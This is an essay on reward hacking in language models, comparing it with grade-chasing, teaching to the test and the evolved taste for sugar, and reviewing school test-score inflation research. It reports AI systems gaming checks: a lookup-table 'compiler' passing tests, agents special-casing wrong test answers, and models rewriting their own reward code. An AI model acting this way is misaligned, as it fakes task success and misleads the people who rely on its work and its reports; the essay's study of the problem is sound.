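# Grade-chasing, teaching to the test and reward hacking in language models

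## Reward hacking and its two human comparisons

Reward hacking is a failure of AI systems that learn from scores. The system does well on the measure its developers use to train or test it, but does not do what they wanted the measure to check. One coding model had to write a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a machine can run. Compilers are hard to build because they must handle programs nobody has written yet. The model instead produced 2,900 lines of code built around a lookup table of the inputs from its tests, so its program could pass those tests without compiling anything.

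In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents (language models that write, run and revise code on their own) 30 programming jobs, ranging from a reader for a common data format to the core of an operating system. Each job came with a written specification and a set of visible tests, each checking one feature. A second, hidden set tested the same features in combination, as real use would. If one visible test checked that a database could join two tables and another that it could group rows, a hidden test might ask for both in a single query. The researchers measured reward hacking as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones, so an agent that scores 100% and 60% has a gap of 40 points. Nearly every agent came close to a perfect visible score. On jobs whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, the worst gap was about 21 points.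 Above 25,000 lines it reached 100 points, meaning that some agent passed all the visible tests but none of the hidden ones.

That gap can overstate reward hacking, because an agent that worked honestly but failed to make the parts fit together would show one too. Weaker models did have larger gaps, as one would expect if incompetence were the cause. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks that no honest program can pass. It alters tests so that they contradict the instructions. For example, the model must write a function that recognises prime numbers, but one test accepts only the answer that 7 is not prime. A model can pass by adding a line that gives the wrong answer only for 7. The instructions told models to put the specification first, so every pass was a cheat. GPT-5, the best performer among the 2025 models in the study, passed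 76% of the tasks in one set drawn from real software projects and 2.9% in a set of short self-contained puzzles.

### Terms

A test suite is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what somebody wants. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists others, such as user ratings for helpful conversation and benchmark scores for competence. Proxies are unavoidable because a training program needs a number, and nobody can express "good software" as one. Problems start when a model learns to score well on the proxy without achieving the real aim.

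Developers train a language model in stages. The model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first stage, it learns to predict huge amounts of mostly human text. A procedure called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and further adjustments make the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The score does not show how the model earned it, so a lookup table and a real compiler that both pass every test get the same reinforcement.

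A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, so one hacked test does not establish it. On one set of tasks, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% by changing the instructions while keeping the weights the same. The loose instructions asked the model to pass the tests, and the strict ones told it to stop and report any test that looked wrong. Showing that a model is disposed to hack therefore requires more than one prompt and more than one kind of task.

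People who try to predict how a model with such a disposition would behave often draw on two quite different human comparisons, the student who works for the mark and the taste for sugar.

### Two layers of training in one person

The two cases differ because two processes shape what a person wants, and they run at very different speeds. The slower one is natural selection. People whose genes helped them survive and raise children left more descendants, so those genes spread over many generations. A genome is far too small to hold instructions for every situation in a life, but genes can build a brain with some sources of reward already in it, so that sweetness is pleasant and injury hurts without any teaching. A liking that genes build this way is an inborn appetite.

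The fast process is lifetime learning, which is everything a person or animal learns from its own experience. Inborn rewards drive much of this learning. A small child likes sugar at first taste but has to learn that the van with the jingle sells ice cream. The desire for good school marks comes later and is not inborn. A child comes to want good marks because they have brought praise, relief or something else that already felt good, and in time may want them without thinking about where that desire came from.

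In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope roughly estimates how much more often a brain adjusts than natural selection does. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when AI abilities leap ahead of the methods for keeping AI in line.) If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments over a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes one step. The brain's adjustments are lost when the person dies, except for what culture passes on.

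Grade-chasing, the habit of working for the mark instead of for understanding, is learned within a lifetime, while the sweet tooth evolved over many generations. Whether a model's reward hacking resembles the habit or the appetite depends partly on whether its training is more like learning or evolution, which is a long-running dispute.

### The appetite comparison

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, brought the appetite comparison to a wide audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky had been using it for years. His essay *Thou Art Godshatter* imagines creatures that, unlike humans, care only about passing on their genes. They would eat because they had reasoned that food is necessary for reproduction, and would give up candy as soon as it became bad for them.

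AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) relates the book's comparison between human evolution and AI training. In prehistory, people who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive. Selection favoured people who enjoyed the taste of sugar rather than giving them a desire for calories, but at the time both led to much the same behaviour. People later gained control over their surroundings and invented sucralose, which satisfies the taste but supplies no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to go the same way. Because developers can reward only outward behaviour, the model acquires some drive that happened to go along with the rewarded behaviour. A model with more power over its surroundings may satisfy that drive with something as far from human welfare as sucralose is from sugar.

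An AI's inner drive can differ from what its developers rewarded because many drives would have produced the same behaviour. The book's online supplement gives an example on a page headed *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was …*. An AI that has learned to paint a barn red may care about red barns, but it may equally care about smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from the owner. Training based only on the painted barn cannot distinguish between these drives, which lead to different behaviour once the barn is finished.

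The comparison rests on this mismatch between what the process selected for and what the resulting creature wants. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares separates the mismatch from bolder claims. He hopes it is uncontroversial that people do not literally aim at spreading their genes, and regularly trade that off against other things. He grants that people could dispute whether an AI whose goals included goodness only in the way human values include genetic fitness would make a poor future. The supplement backs the modest claim with an online poll, which offered people a chance to have one of their chromosomes placed in a million children around the world, for a dollar. This is genetically equivalent to having some 21,700 children of one's own, yet about 49% of more than 1,500 respondents turned it down. Yudkowsky and Soares say not to take the poll too seriously (a "shady superbeing"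 made the offer, and many of the voters follow Yudkowsky online), but the modest claim doesn't depend much on it, since the near-absence of queues at sperm banks is also evidence that people do not aim to spread their genes.

Yudkowsky and Soares use ice cream to make a separate point about prediction. They imagine aliens who know that selection gave humans a craving for fat, sugar and salt. The aliens might guess that humans would love bear fat with honey and salt flakes, and would not think of ice cream. A blogger tried the recipe on fellow writers and described the result in *And it was surprisingly good*. Of six people who filled in a survey, three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat and one scored them equal. Six volunteers are too few to show which one people prefer. One of the post's readers raised a more relevant objection, that the aliens could have made a better prediction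 with a little effort, because people mass-produce what they can farm, which includes cream and plant sugar but not bear fat. If that is right, the drives that training leaves behind are less mysterious than the book suggests. The mismatch would remain, though, because being predictable does not make ice cream any better for people's descendants.

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares stress a difference between natural selection and gradient descent. Selection has to fit everything it finds into a genome of about 750 megabytes, whereas gradient descent adjusts every one of a model's parameters directly. They take this as further bad news. They think some humans are honest partly because a few genes could not encode a full guide to when lying is safe, whereas gradient descent has enough room to encode one.

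### The case for lifetime learning

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the comparison differently in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system as broadly capable as a person). He matches the human genome with the code that engineers write for training and running a model, a person's lifetime of learning with the training run, and the adult with the trained model. Evolution has no part in this comparison because engineers do the work that evolution did for the genome.

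Byrnes's main argument is that evolution would be a good guide only if an automatic search discovered a learning algorithm from scratch, as natural selection discovered the brain's, without the engineers understanding it. But people, he says, have invented and programmed every well-known learning algorithm. He thinks this is because automatic search is good at finding things that are very complicated but take little computing power to run, such as the rules for telling a truck from a bus in a photograph. Learning algorithms rest on a few simple principles but can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, so trying out millions of them is a poor way to find a good one.

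Byrnes was writing about how a future AGI would be developed, not about reward hacking in chatbots, so his argument only partly applies here. He also points out that people keep learning while they think through a problem, whereas GPT-3, the OpenAI model he had in mind, does not update its weights while it answers. He expects very difficult problems in getting an AI's inner goals right however engineers build it, including through lifetime learning.

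Pope attacks the appetite comparison more directly. In the usual account, evolution trained humans on the savannah, and that training misfired when the modern world "deployed" them among supermarkets. Pope objects that no human being has gone through this. The brain of someone alive today started fresh and has learned from its own rewards in a world with supermarkets. Ancestral and modern humans are therefore two separate training runs of one system on different data. The difference between them is not evidence about what happens when a single trained system moves to a new setting, which is the case developers worry about.

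He also answers the point about ice cream in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He argues that natural selection had no chance to act against a liking for ice cream, because there was none in the ancestral environment, whereas AI developers can penalise a model for behaviour they do not want. This is a strong reply where developers can see the behaviour. It works less well for reward hacking, because a successful hack is by definition something that the measure in use has scored as good work. Developers relying on the visible tests alone would have rewarded the lookup-table compiler, and they would have needed a second, better check to penalise it.

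This debate rests on an older disagreement about how much of the adult mind genes specify. Byrnes, answering a question that CuriousApe11 (2023) posed in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, wrote that evolution mostly produces a learning algorithm and its reward function, and that the rest comes from experience. He contrasted this with the view of psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who think experience matters less, and placed Yudkowsky and Soares nearer to them. The more of the adult mind someone thinks genes specify, the more instructive they will find the example of evolution.

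Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* offers a third mapping. It compares pretraining to evolution, describing it as a slow, resource-intensive compression of human experience, and compares what the finished model does in use to lifetime learning. On this mapping, an inborn appetite would correspond to something a model acquires in pretraining.

### The school comparison is already in use

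AI researchers have drawn comparisons with the classroom for some time. *Specification gaming*, a survey from the AI company DeepMind (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), opens with a student who copies another's homework to get the right answers and learns nothing. Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses its purpose, and reward hacking is the same thing where the objective is a score. The survey also describes a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm raised that face by flipping the block upside down instead of stacking it.

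Four years later, the AI company Anthropic used a different school example in *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), a paper about an experiment on language models. The paper opens with "teaching to the test", in which teachers focus lessons on what an exam is known to contain and pupils miss a broader education. Anthropic's researchers rewarded models for small dishonesties, such as flattering a user's political views, and looked for worse behaviour in settings where they had not rewarded dishonesty. Models that had completed the training rewrote the code that calculated their own reward a few times in every few thousand trials.

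The two comparisons differ in who responds to the incentive. A pupil who copies homework is gaming the grader. In teaching to the test, the teacher responds to the incentive, and the pupils may be working hard and honestly. A model under training resembles both kinds of pupil. It produces the answers, like the pupil who copies, and it has no say in what its training aims at, like the pupils who are taught to the test. DeepMind and Anthropic both use school to explain reward hacking to newcomers, but neither goes on to ask what education researchers have learned about how grade-chasing starts and stops, which is where the comparison would become useful.

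### What each comparison predicts

A comparison is useful for prediction only if it can turn out wrong. The table below applies the appetite comparison and the grade-chasing form of the school comparison to the same three questions, and lists a result that would count against each answer.

| | If hacking is like grade-chasing | If hacking is like a sweet tooth |
|---|---|---|
| How does the disposition form? | Exploits that pay off in the model's own reinforcement learning create it. *Wrong if* models that never earned reward this way hack just as often. | It is there before any exploit has paid. *Wrong if* hacking stays near zero until exploits begin to earn reward. |
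| Does it outlast its payoff? | No. If training continues and exploits earn nothing, hacking fades. *Wrong if* the rate holds up. | Yes. Hacking goes on although it earns nothing. *Wrong if* the rate soon drops back to where it started. |
| What removes it? | Rewarding honest work and penalising exploits. *Wrong if* hacking survives on tasks that the retraining left out. | Only redoing the stage of training that built it; a later penalty holds hacking down where it applies. *Wrong if* brief retraining ends hacking everywhere. |

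Most of these answers are reconstructed from the logic of each comparison. Pope has given the answer about penalties in general terms, saying that developers can train against what they do not want. Yudkowsky and Soares have given a broad version of the appetite comparison's "yes" to the second question, since they expect drives from training to persist in new surroundings and produce new behaviour there. They have not said that reward hacking in particular would survive further training under a repaired grader. The appetite comparison's answer about when hacking forms is furthest from anything they have written. They compare the whole of training to natural selection, so in their view a drive could form during reinforcement learning. To conclude that hacking must be present before the first rewarded exploit, one has to compare pretraining to evolution, as Buckman does.

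The second question needs some care with the word "payoff". Sucralose gives the body no energy, so the benefit that selection once acted on is gone, but it still tastes sweet, and the eater still gets the inborn reward. A student whose school abolishes marks has lost the reward that kept the habit going. For a model, the payoff is the score in training, and hacking no longer raises that score once developers repair the grader. The appetite comparison can then hold only if something inside the model sustains the behaviour without the score, as pleasure does for the eater. A fair test also has to let the model learn after the repair. If developers freeze the weights, the model will hack as much as before under either comparison, because it cannot learn that hacking no longer raises its score.

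## How schools raise scores without raising learning

Schools are a good place to study how people respond when scores carry rewards, because governments introduce the rewards on known dates and researchers can give pupils a second test to check whether higher scores reflect learning. Most of the evidence is about teachers and head teachers, whose pay, jobs or reputations may depend on their pupils' scores, and not about pupils' own motives.

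### A test as a sample

A test can cover only a small sample of a year of school mathematics, much as a pollster interviews a thousand voters to learn about millions. A score of 70% is useful because it suggests that the pupil has learned about 70% of the year's material. That inference fails if someone works only on the sampled material. Similarly, a political party that knew which thousand voters the pollster would call could campaign only to them and rise in the poll without gaining votes anywhere else.

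Suppose a subject has 100 topics and the test always covers the same 20. One class knows 50 topics, spread evenly over the subject, so it knows 10 of the 20 on the test and scores 50%. Another class knows all 20 tested topics and 20 of the other 80. It scores 100%, although it knows only 40 topics. If the test covered 20 topics chosen at random each year, the first class would average 50% and the second 40%, which would rank them correctly. Both tests cover the same number of topics, so the first one ranks the classes wrongly because its topics are predictable.

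If these are the same school's classes before and after its teachers worked out which topics come up, the score has doubled while the pupils know a fifth less. Researchers call the part of a rise in scores that does not reflect a rise in learning "score inflation". Here, the whole rise is inflation. To detect it, researchers use an audit test, a second test of the same subject that teachers have had little reason to prepare for because it has no rewards attached. The hidden tests in *SpecBench* serve the same purpose for coding agents.

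Real tests vary more than this, but they still repeat material from year to year. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, a review of research on American school testing, describe an analysis of 138 pairs of state tests and state standards (the official lists of what pupils should learn), in which some parts of the standards went untested year after year. In the 1990s, Texas published its questions after each round of testing, and Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, note that the next year's questions were very similar in format and content. Test-makers have a good reason to repeat material, because scores are easier to compare from one year to the next when the tests are much alike.

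The social scientist Donald Campbell warned in 1979 that when more decisions depend on a quantitative indicator, people come under more pressure to corrupt it, and the indicator is more likely to damage the very activity that it should be tracking. This general problem is now called Campbell's law. The example above involves both harms, since the perfect score misleads parents and the pupils miss out on ten topics.

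### Why effort moves to what is measured

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom offered an explanation in 1991 with their multitask model. In a simple version, a teacher spends *t* hours a week on tested material and *u* hours on untested material, and chooses them to make this sum as large as possible:

*s* + *b* × *t* − *C*(*t* + *u*)

Here *s* is a fixed salary, *b* is the reward that an hour on tested material brings through higher scores, and *C* is the strain of the total hours worked. Teachers who like their job would rather work than sit idle, so *C* is lowest at, say, 40 hours a week and not at zero. Without a bonus, *b* is zero, and the teacher works 40 hours and divides them however the school asks. With a bonus, moving an hour from untested to tested material earns *b* and adds no strain, because the total stays the same. In this version of the model, even a tiny bonus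 leads the teacher to move every hour to tested material.

Real teachers care what their pupils learn, so the shift is only partial. But the model implies that if an employer can measure only part of what it wants, a flat salary may work better than a bonus, even if it measures that part perfectly. According to a column on VoxEU, American states began tying rewards and sanctions for teachers to test scores in the late 1980s and 1990s, and supporters spoke of bringing business practices into schools. The column notes the irony that, in the same years, economists were trying to explain why firms so rarely tie pay to objective measures.

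Daniel Koretz, an education researcher who has studied score inflation since the 1980s, distinguishes between several ways teachers can raise scores. Some, such as giving more lessons or explaining better, are plainly good and should raise results on any fair test of the subject. Reallocation means moving time from untested to tested material, as in the multitask model. Coaching targets features of the test that are not part of the subject. For example, a teacher might show pupils how to cross out the silly answers to a multiple-choice question and guess among the rest, which will not help them when a question has no answers to choose from. Cheating, such as correcting pupils' answer sheets, adds nothing to what pupils know.

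Reallocation is hard to judge because pupils do learn the tested topics. If a state puts more fractions on the test because it thinks its schools neglect them, it wants teaching to shift towards fractions. The score becomes inflated when people still treat it as a measure of the whole subject. Ho and Polikoff, following Koretz, reject the claim by some supporters of testing that the solution is a test good enough to be worth teaching to. However good the questions are, teachers can raise scores faster than they raise knowledge of the subject if the test samples the subject predictably and there are rewards for doing well.

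### A district that changed its test

Researchers can separate learning from preparation for a particular test by bringing back a test that teachers have stopped preparing for. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) did this in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, which studied a large, poor urban school district in the United States. Up to 1986 the district had used a commercial multiple-choice test, called Test C in the study. It then switched to a similar one, Test B, and published every school's results. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools.

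The results are grade equivalents, in which 3.7 is the score of a typical pupil in the seventh month of third grade. In mathematics, the median school in the sample scored 4.25 on Test C in 1986 and 3.7 in the first Test B results a year later. By 1990 the Test B median had climbed back to 4.3, so readers of the published figures would have concluded that the district had recovered. On Test C, however, the 1990 pupils scored only 3.83, about four months behind the pupils of 1986. The gap between the two 1990 scores was also larger than it looks, because Test C's scale was seven years older than Test B's and more lenient. On a more recent scale, the gap was about six months. Five of the 36 schools scored a year or more lower on Test C than on Test B, and one scored more than three years lower.

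Lack of effort on a test that did not count is unlikely to explain much of the gap, and neither is memorising the official questions. The researchers gave about 135 pupils in each subject a second version of Test B, with different questions and nothing at stake, and scores came within a month of the official ones. Preparation for the kind of questions on Test B seems to have carried over from one version to the other, but not to Test C.

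The results for reading were less clear. Scores on Test C had fallen by about four months since 1986, as in mathematics, but the middle school did about equally well on the two tests in 1990. In *Source of Lake Wobegon*, the testing researcher Richard Phelps objects that the evidence for blaming high stakes is thin, and that much of it comes from this one study of an unnamed district with unnamed tests. The researchers had promised anonymity to get the district to take part, but it is a weakness because nobody can check how closely the tests matched. The case for blaming high stakes no longer depends on this district alone.

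When the tests changed, teachers may have dropped the tricks specific to the old test but kept the habit of preparing children for whichever test counted. Whatever they had been doing to prepare children for Test C was of no further use after 1986, and the third-graders of 1990 showed little sign of it. Preparation for Test B had taken its place, and most of the recovery in mathematics came between the new test's first and second years.

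### State tests against a national one

The usual audit test for whole states is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). The US government gives it to samples of pupils, and no teacher is paid or punished for the results. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the test as a whole can cover much more of a subject than an ordinary exam.

In the early 1990s, Kentucky introduced a test called KIRIS that relied heavily on written answers, in the hope that preparing for it would amount to good teaching. Education Week (1998) reported that teachers across the state stood to earn millions of dollars in bonuses, while schools that did badly could face outside intervention. Scores rose fast, but *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) found that teachers credited the gains far more to test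 preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) then compared the gains with NAEP results. In fourth-grade reading, KIRIS scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, with no increase in NAEP scores.

Gains in the table are divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out pupils' scores are, so that gains on different tests can be compared. For comparison, an experiment in Tennessee found that small classes raised third-graders' reading scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

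| Where and when | Gain on state test | Gain on NAEP | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, grade 4 reading, 1992–94 | about 0.75 | none | RAND |
| Texas, grade 4 reading, 1994–98 | 0.31 to 0.49, depending on ethnic group | 0.13 to 0.15 | Klein and colleagues |
| New York, grade 8 mathematics, 2005–09 | over 0.5 | under 0.1 | Ho and Polikoff |
| 26 states, 2003–05 | 0.12 | 0.03 | Ho and Polikoff |
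| Four states, mathematics, 1992–2003 | 0.09 a year | 0.05 a year | Ho and Polikoff |
| Four states, reading, 1992–2003 | 0.06 a year | 0.02 a year | Ho and Polikoff |

If NAEP is the right measure, a little over half of the mathematics gain in the four states was real, but only a quarter of the gain in the larger group of 26. Ho and Polikoff list other reasons the results of the two tests could differ. Weaker pupils might start skipping the state test, pupils might try harder on it as the stakes rise, or teachers might follow the state's curriculum more closely, which a state is entitled to want. Still, Klein and colleagues question whether reading and mathematics in Texas can be very different from reading and mathematics in the rest of the country.

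Texas made this argument famous, because politicians and journalists spoke of a "Texas miracle". Most strikingly, black and Hispanic pupils seemed to be catching up with white pupils. The gap between black and white pupils shrank substantially on the state test but grew slightly on NAEP, and by 1998 the gap on the state test was about half the size of the gap on NAEP. Klein and colleagues suggest that schools with many poor and minority pupils may have been doing the most test preparation. They add that the state test was too easy for some pupils, who had no room left to improve, which would also have narrowed the gap.

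Klein and colleagues also gave three tests of their own, one in mathematics and two in science, to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools a few weeks after the state test. Pupils who did well on the state mathematics test tended to do well on the researchers' mathematics test, which required written answers. The correlation was 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Comparing school averages normally strengthens such a correlation, because individual good and bad days cancel out, but here it fell to 0.02. The researchers' three tests agreed well with each other at school level, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. Some schools may have drilled for the state test much harder than others, which would raise scores across a whole school and scramble the ranking of schools, but leave the order of pupils within each school much the same. The result is odd for a test that was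 supposed to show which schools were good, but Klein and colleagues were rightly wary of drawing conclusions from 20 schools that they had not chosen to be representative.

### Which pupils, which subjects and whose pencil

In 1996, Chicago began holding schools and pupils accountable for their scores on a standard test. It put 71 elementary schools on probation in the first year, and staff there were extremely worried about their jobs, the economist Brian Jacob writes in *High Stakes in Chicago*, published in Education Next. Scores rose substantially. In a fuller 2005 study, Jacob found that they had risen faster than Chicago's earlier trend and faster than in other large Midwestern cities, so the policy probably caused the rise. But younger pupils made no extra progress on a separate state test that carried little weight. Schools also placed more children in special education, held more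 of them back a year and spent less time on science and social studies.

Under the federal No Child Left Behind Act, passed in 2001, schools were judged mainly by the share of pupils above a pass mark. Helping a very weak pupil improve did not raise that figure if the pupil still failed, and neither did helping one who would have passed anyway. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) examines Chicago after the new law and after the city's own similar reforms of 1996. Reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range, but not for the weakest. In slides about the study, Neal and Schanzenbach quote a press account in which staff "were told to cross off the kids who would never pass". The pupils in the middle may have learned more, so their gains need not be score inflation. But the schools were still gaming the measure, because the law was supposed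 to help the pupils they crossed off. Ho and Polikoff cite other work on pupils' results that failed to reproduce this pattern.

Some teachers cheated. Jacob and the economist Steven Levitt searched Chicago's results for classes in which many pupils gave the same unlikely run of answers and scores rose sharply one year, then fell back the next. They concluded in 2003 that about 5% of teachers had probably cheated. In Atlanta, 11 teachers were later convicted on racketeering charges. The Chicago rate is high for conduct that can end a career, but it also suggests that most teachers under the same pressure did not cheat. Score inflation as large as Kentucky's or New York's more likely came from reallocation and coaching, which are legal and which many teachers would not consider dishonest.

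### Some of the gains were real

No Child Left Behind raised elementary school mathematics scores on NAEP, a test nobody had a reason to drill for, so teachers did more than game the tests. In 2011, Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob compared states where the law introduced consequences for schools with states that already had them. Ho and Polikoff give Dee and Jacob's estimate of the gain as about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is about as large as the effect of small classes in Tennessee. A second team found similar gains in elementary mathematics and some in middle school. The effects on reading were weaker or absent.

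Several researchers have compared schools that narrowly escaped sanctions with schools that narrowly incurred them. They found that pressure raised achievement in North Carolina, Wisconsin and Kentucky, had little effect in Louisiana or Michigan, and had either no effect or a harmful one in New York State. The US National Research Council concluded in 2011 that gains on low-stakes tests tended to be small, and were effectively zero for a number of programmes. Ho and Polikoff are more positive, partly because they give weight to newer studies and partly because they do not consider a gain of a fifth of a standard deviation small. But they are pessimistic about the later push under President Obama to evaluate individual teachers partly by their pupils' scores. A national study in 2024 estimated that this policy had no effect on achievement.

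The best evidence on lasting effects comes from Texas in the years of the "miracle". David Deming and colleagues (2016) followed pupils from Texas high schools into adult life. In schools at risk of a "low performing" label, pupils scored higher on the state test, more of them entered and finished college, and they earned more at 25. In higher-performing schools the effect was negative, which the researchers attribute to schools moving weak pupils into categories, such as special education, that excused them from the test. The same test, with the same rewards, produced real learning in some schools and gaming in others. Schools probably took whichever was the easier way to a better rating, and a school can exempt all its failing pupils only if it has few of them.

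### What has reduced the gaming

A school system can lower the reward for higher scores (*b* in the multitask formula), or it can test more of the subject, so that moving hours towards tested material does less harm. It can also take away the opportunity to cheat.

Replacing the test is the simplest way to keep teachers from predicting it, but the 1991 study suggests that this works only briefly. Derek Neal has proposed a lasting solution that uses two tests. One would stay nearly the same each year to track progress, and nobody's job would depend on it. The other would determine rewards, and its writers could change the topics and question types as much as they liked. Because this second test would only compare schools within a single year, its scores would not need to be on the same scale as last year's. In theory, teachers who could not predict the questions would have to teach the whole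 curriculum. This matches the worked example above, in which drawing fresh topics at random ranks the two classes correctly.

In 2010, Koretz and the Dutch researcher Anton Béguin proposed a cheaper approach, which is to hide a few audit questions in the ordinary test. Some would cover parts of the subject that the test usually leaves out. Others would ask about familiar material in an unfamiliar way, so that a class that had learned only the usual format would do worse on them. Koretz and colleagues concluded in 2016 that the approach was promising in theory but hard in practice. Tests have little room for extra questions, and parts of a subject are often left out because testing them is expensive. Audit questions also only measure score inflation, and would not reduce it unless schools faced some consequence when it was found.

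Lowering the stakes gives schools less reason to game the tests. Koretz favours smaller rewards, or rewards spread over several measures, and targets that schools can reach, unlike No Child Left Behind's demand that every pupil be proficient by 2014. The law that replaced it in 2015 limited sanctions mostly to the lowest-scoring 5% of schools and made states count more than test scores. But lowering the stakes also gives up some of the benefit, since early research found that publishing schools' results without consequences did less for achievement than systems with consequences. New measures can also be gamed. A school that gets credit for its pupils' improvement since last year has a reason to hold down last year's scores. Ho and Polikoff note that observers' ratings of lessons can change when stakes depend on them.

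The clearest case of gaming coming to an end is New York's high school exams, the Regents, which teachers at the pupil's own school used to mark. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (2019), by Dee, Jacob, Will Dobbie and Jonah Rockoff, found far too many results just above the pass mark and far too few just below it. The economists estimated that teachers had raised the scores of about 40% of the papers that were close to passing. After the state stopped schools from re-marking near misses and New York City moved marking out of pupils' own schools, the excess of results just above the pass mark disappeared.

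The reform worked without retraining teachers or changing what they wanted. The researchers found little sign that school ratings or bonuses had been the motive, and thought it more likely that teachers were trying to spare their pupils the consequences of failing. Being moved over the pass mark raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points, but it also made pupils less likely to go on to advanced courses, perhaps because they moved on without having learned the basics. The reform worked so completely because it removed the opportunity to inflate scores during marking. It could not prevent reallocation or coaching, which happen in the classroom months before the exam is marked.

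## How students come to work for the grade, and how they stop

In *The Lesson to Unlearn*, the programmer and investor Paul Graham (2019) describes how an experienced student would prepare for a medieval history exam two days away. The student would read the lecture notes rather than the best books on the period, because little in those books will be on the exam. They would skip any digression too subtle to become an exam question and memorise the three causes the professor gave for the Schism of 1378, whether or not those were the actual causes. Old exam papers would narrow the work further, because many professors reuse their questions.

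Graham's student treats one exam the way teachers in Texas and Kentucky treated their state tests, and may get a high mark without learning much history. This breaks no rule, and the student may even like the subject. Researchers know a fair amount about how students come to work this way, but less about whether they continue once marks stop mattering.

### How the habit forms

The sociologists Howard Becker, Blanche Geer and Everett Hughes spent three years observing undergraduates at the University of Kansas for *Making the Grade* (1968). Students there used their grade point average as a standard for much of what they did. The sociologists attributed this to the students' situation rather than their characters. Students ran their own friendships as they liked and had some power to bargain with the university in campus politics and on the student newspaper, but they had no say in academic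 matters. Staff chose the courses, set and marked the work, and decided what the marks would lead to. Students talked to each other about this and worked out shared ways of coping, mainly by working for the mark. Not every student did this, and few did it all the time.

Becker later added, in *Making the Grade Revisited*, that lecturers bear much of the blame. A student who follows up an interesting question has less time for the assigned work and gets a lower mark. He also gives examples of people who learn without chasing marks. Music students choose their teachers and help to set the goals. Students at commercial language schools are tested only when they arrive in the country and try to talk to people.

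Psychologists describe the difference as one between mastery goals and performance goals. A student with a mastery goal wants to understand something or get better at it, and judges progress against the task or their own earlier work. A student with a performance goal wants to look able compared with other people. Researchers divide performance goals into approach goals (doing better than others) and avoidance goals (not doing worse). In a summary of earlier research, Benita, Roth and Deci (2014) link mastery goals to a preference for challenging tasks, persistence when work gets difficult, and more enjoyment.

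*Achievement Goal Theory at the Crossroads*, a 2011 review by Senko, Hulleman and Harackiewicz, reports that students who want to outdo others often get higher marks, but students with mastery goals often do not. Corwin Senko and Kenneth Miles had suggested in 2008 that students with mastery goals miss out on higher marks because they spend their time on whatever interests them and neglect the dull material that will be on the exam. If Senko and Miles are right, marks partly reflect how willing students are to study material just because it will be tested.

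Grades can change what pupils are trying to do. Butler (1988), in *Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation*, gave 12 Israeli school classes two kinds of puzzle that children of about 12 enjoy. In one, they made words from a set of letters, scoring one point for a short word and two for a long one. In the other, they came up with inventive ideas, such as unusual uses for an object. Two days later the pupils got their work back. Four classes received a one-sentence comment, such as a suggestion to look for longer words. Four received a grade that ranked them against their classmates, and four received both. All of them then did new puzzles, expecting the same sort of feedback. Three hours later they did a final set, which Butler's assistants told them nobody would mark.

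The table gives average scores on the word puzzles for 132 pupils from the top and bottom quarters of their classes. The first and last puzzles were equally hard. The middle ones were a slightly different type, so their scores are best compared between groups.

| Feedback | Strong pupils: before feedback | Expecting more | Expecting none | Weak pupils: before feedback | Expecting more | Expecting none |
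|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | 18.8 | 25.4 | 24.3 | 10.1 | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Grade | 19.6 | 25.0 | 16.5 | 9.9 | 12.5 | 8.6 |
| Both | 19.6 | 16.8 | 11.8 | 9.6 | 6.6 | 5.8 |

Strong pupils who received grades did as well as those who received comments, as long as they expected another grade. Once they no longer expected one, their scores dropped below where they had started. Pupils who had received only comments kept most of their gains. On the inventive puzzles, graded pupils did worse even while they expected another grade. Butler also measured interest by questionnaire and found that it was highest after comments.

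The comments' advice on scoring better does not by itself explain the result, because the classes that got the same advice plus a grade did worst of all on the word puzzles. A more serious weakness is that Butler assigned whole classes to each kind of feedback but analysed the pupils as if she had assigned them one by one. With four classes in a group, one unruly class could affect the result more than her statistics allow for. If the result is right, it fits the idea that behaviour learned for a score fades when the score is removed. But Butler's puzzles offered no obvious way to cheat the marking, so the behaviour that faded was ordinary effort.

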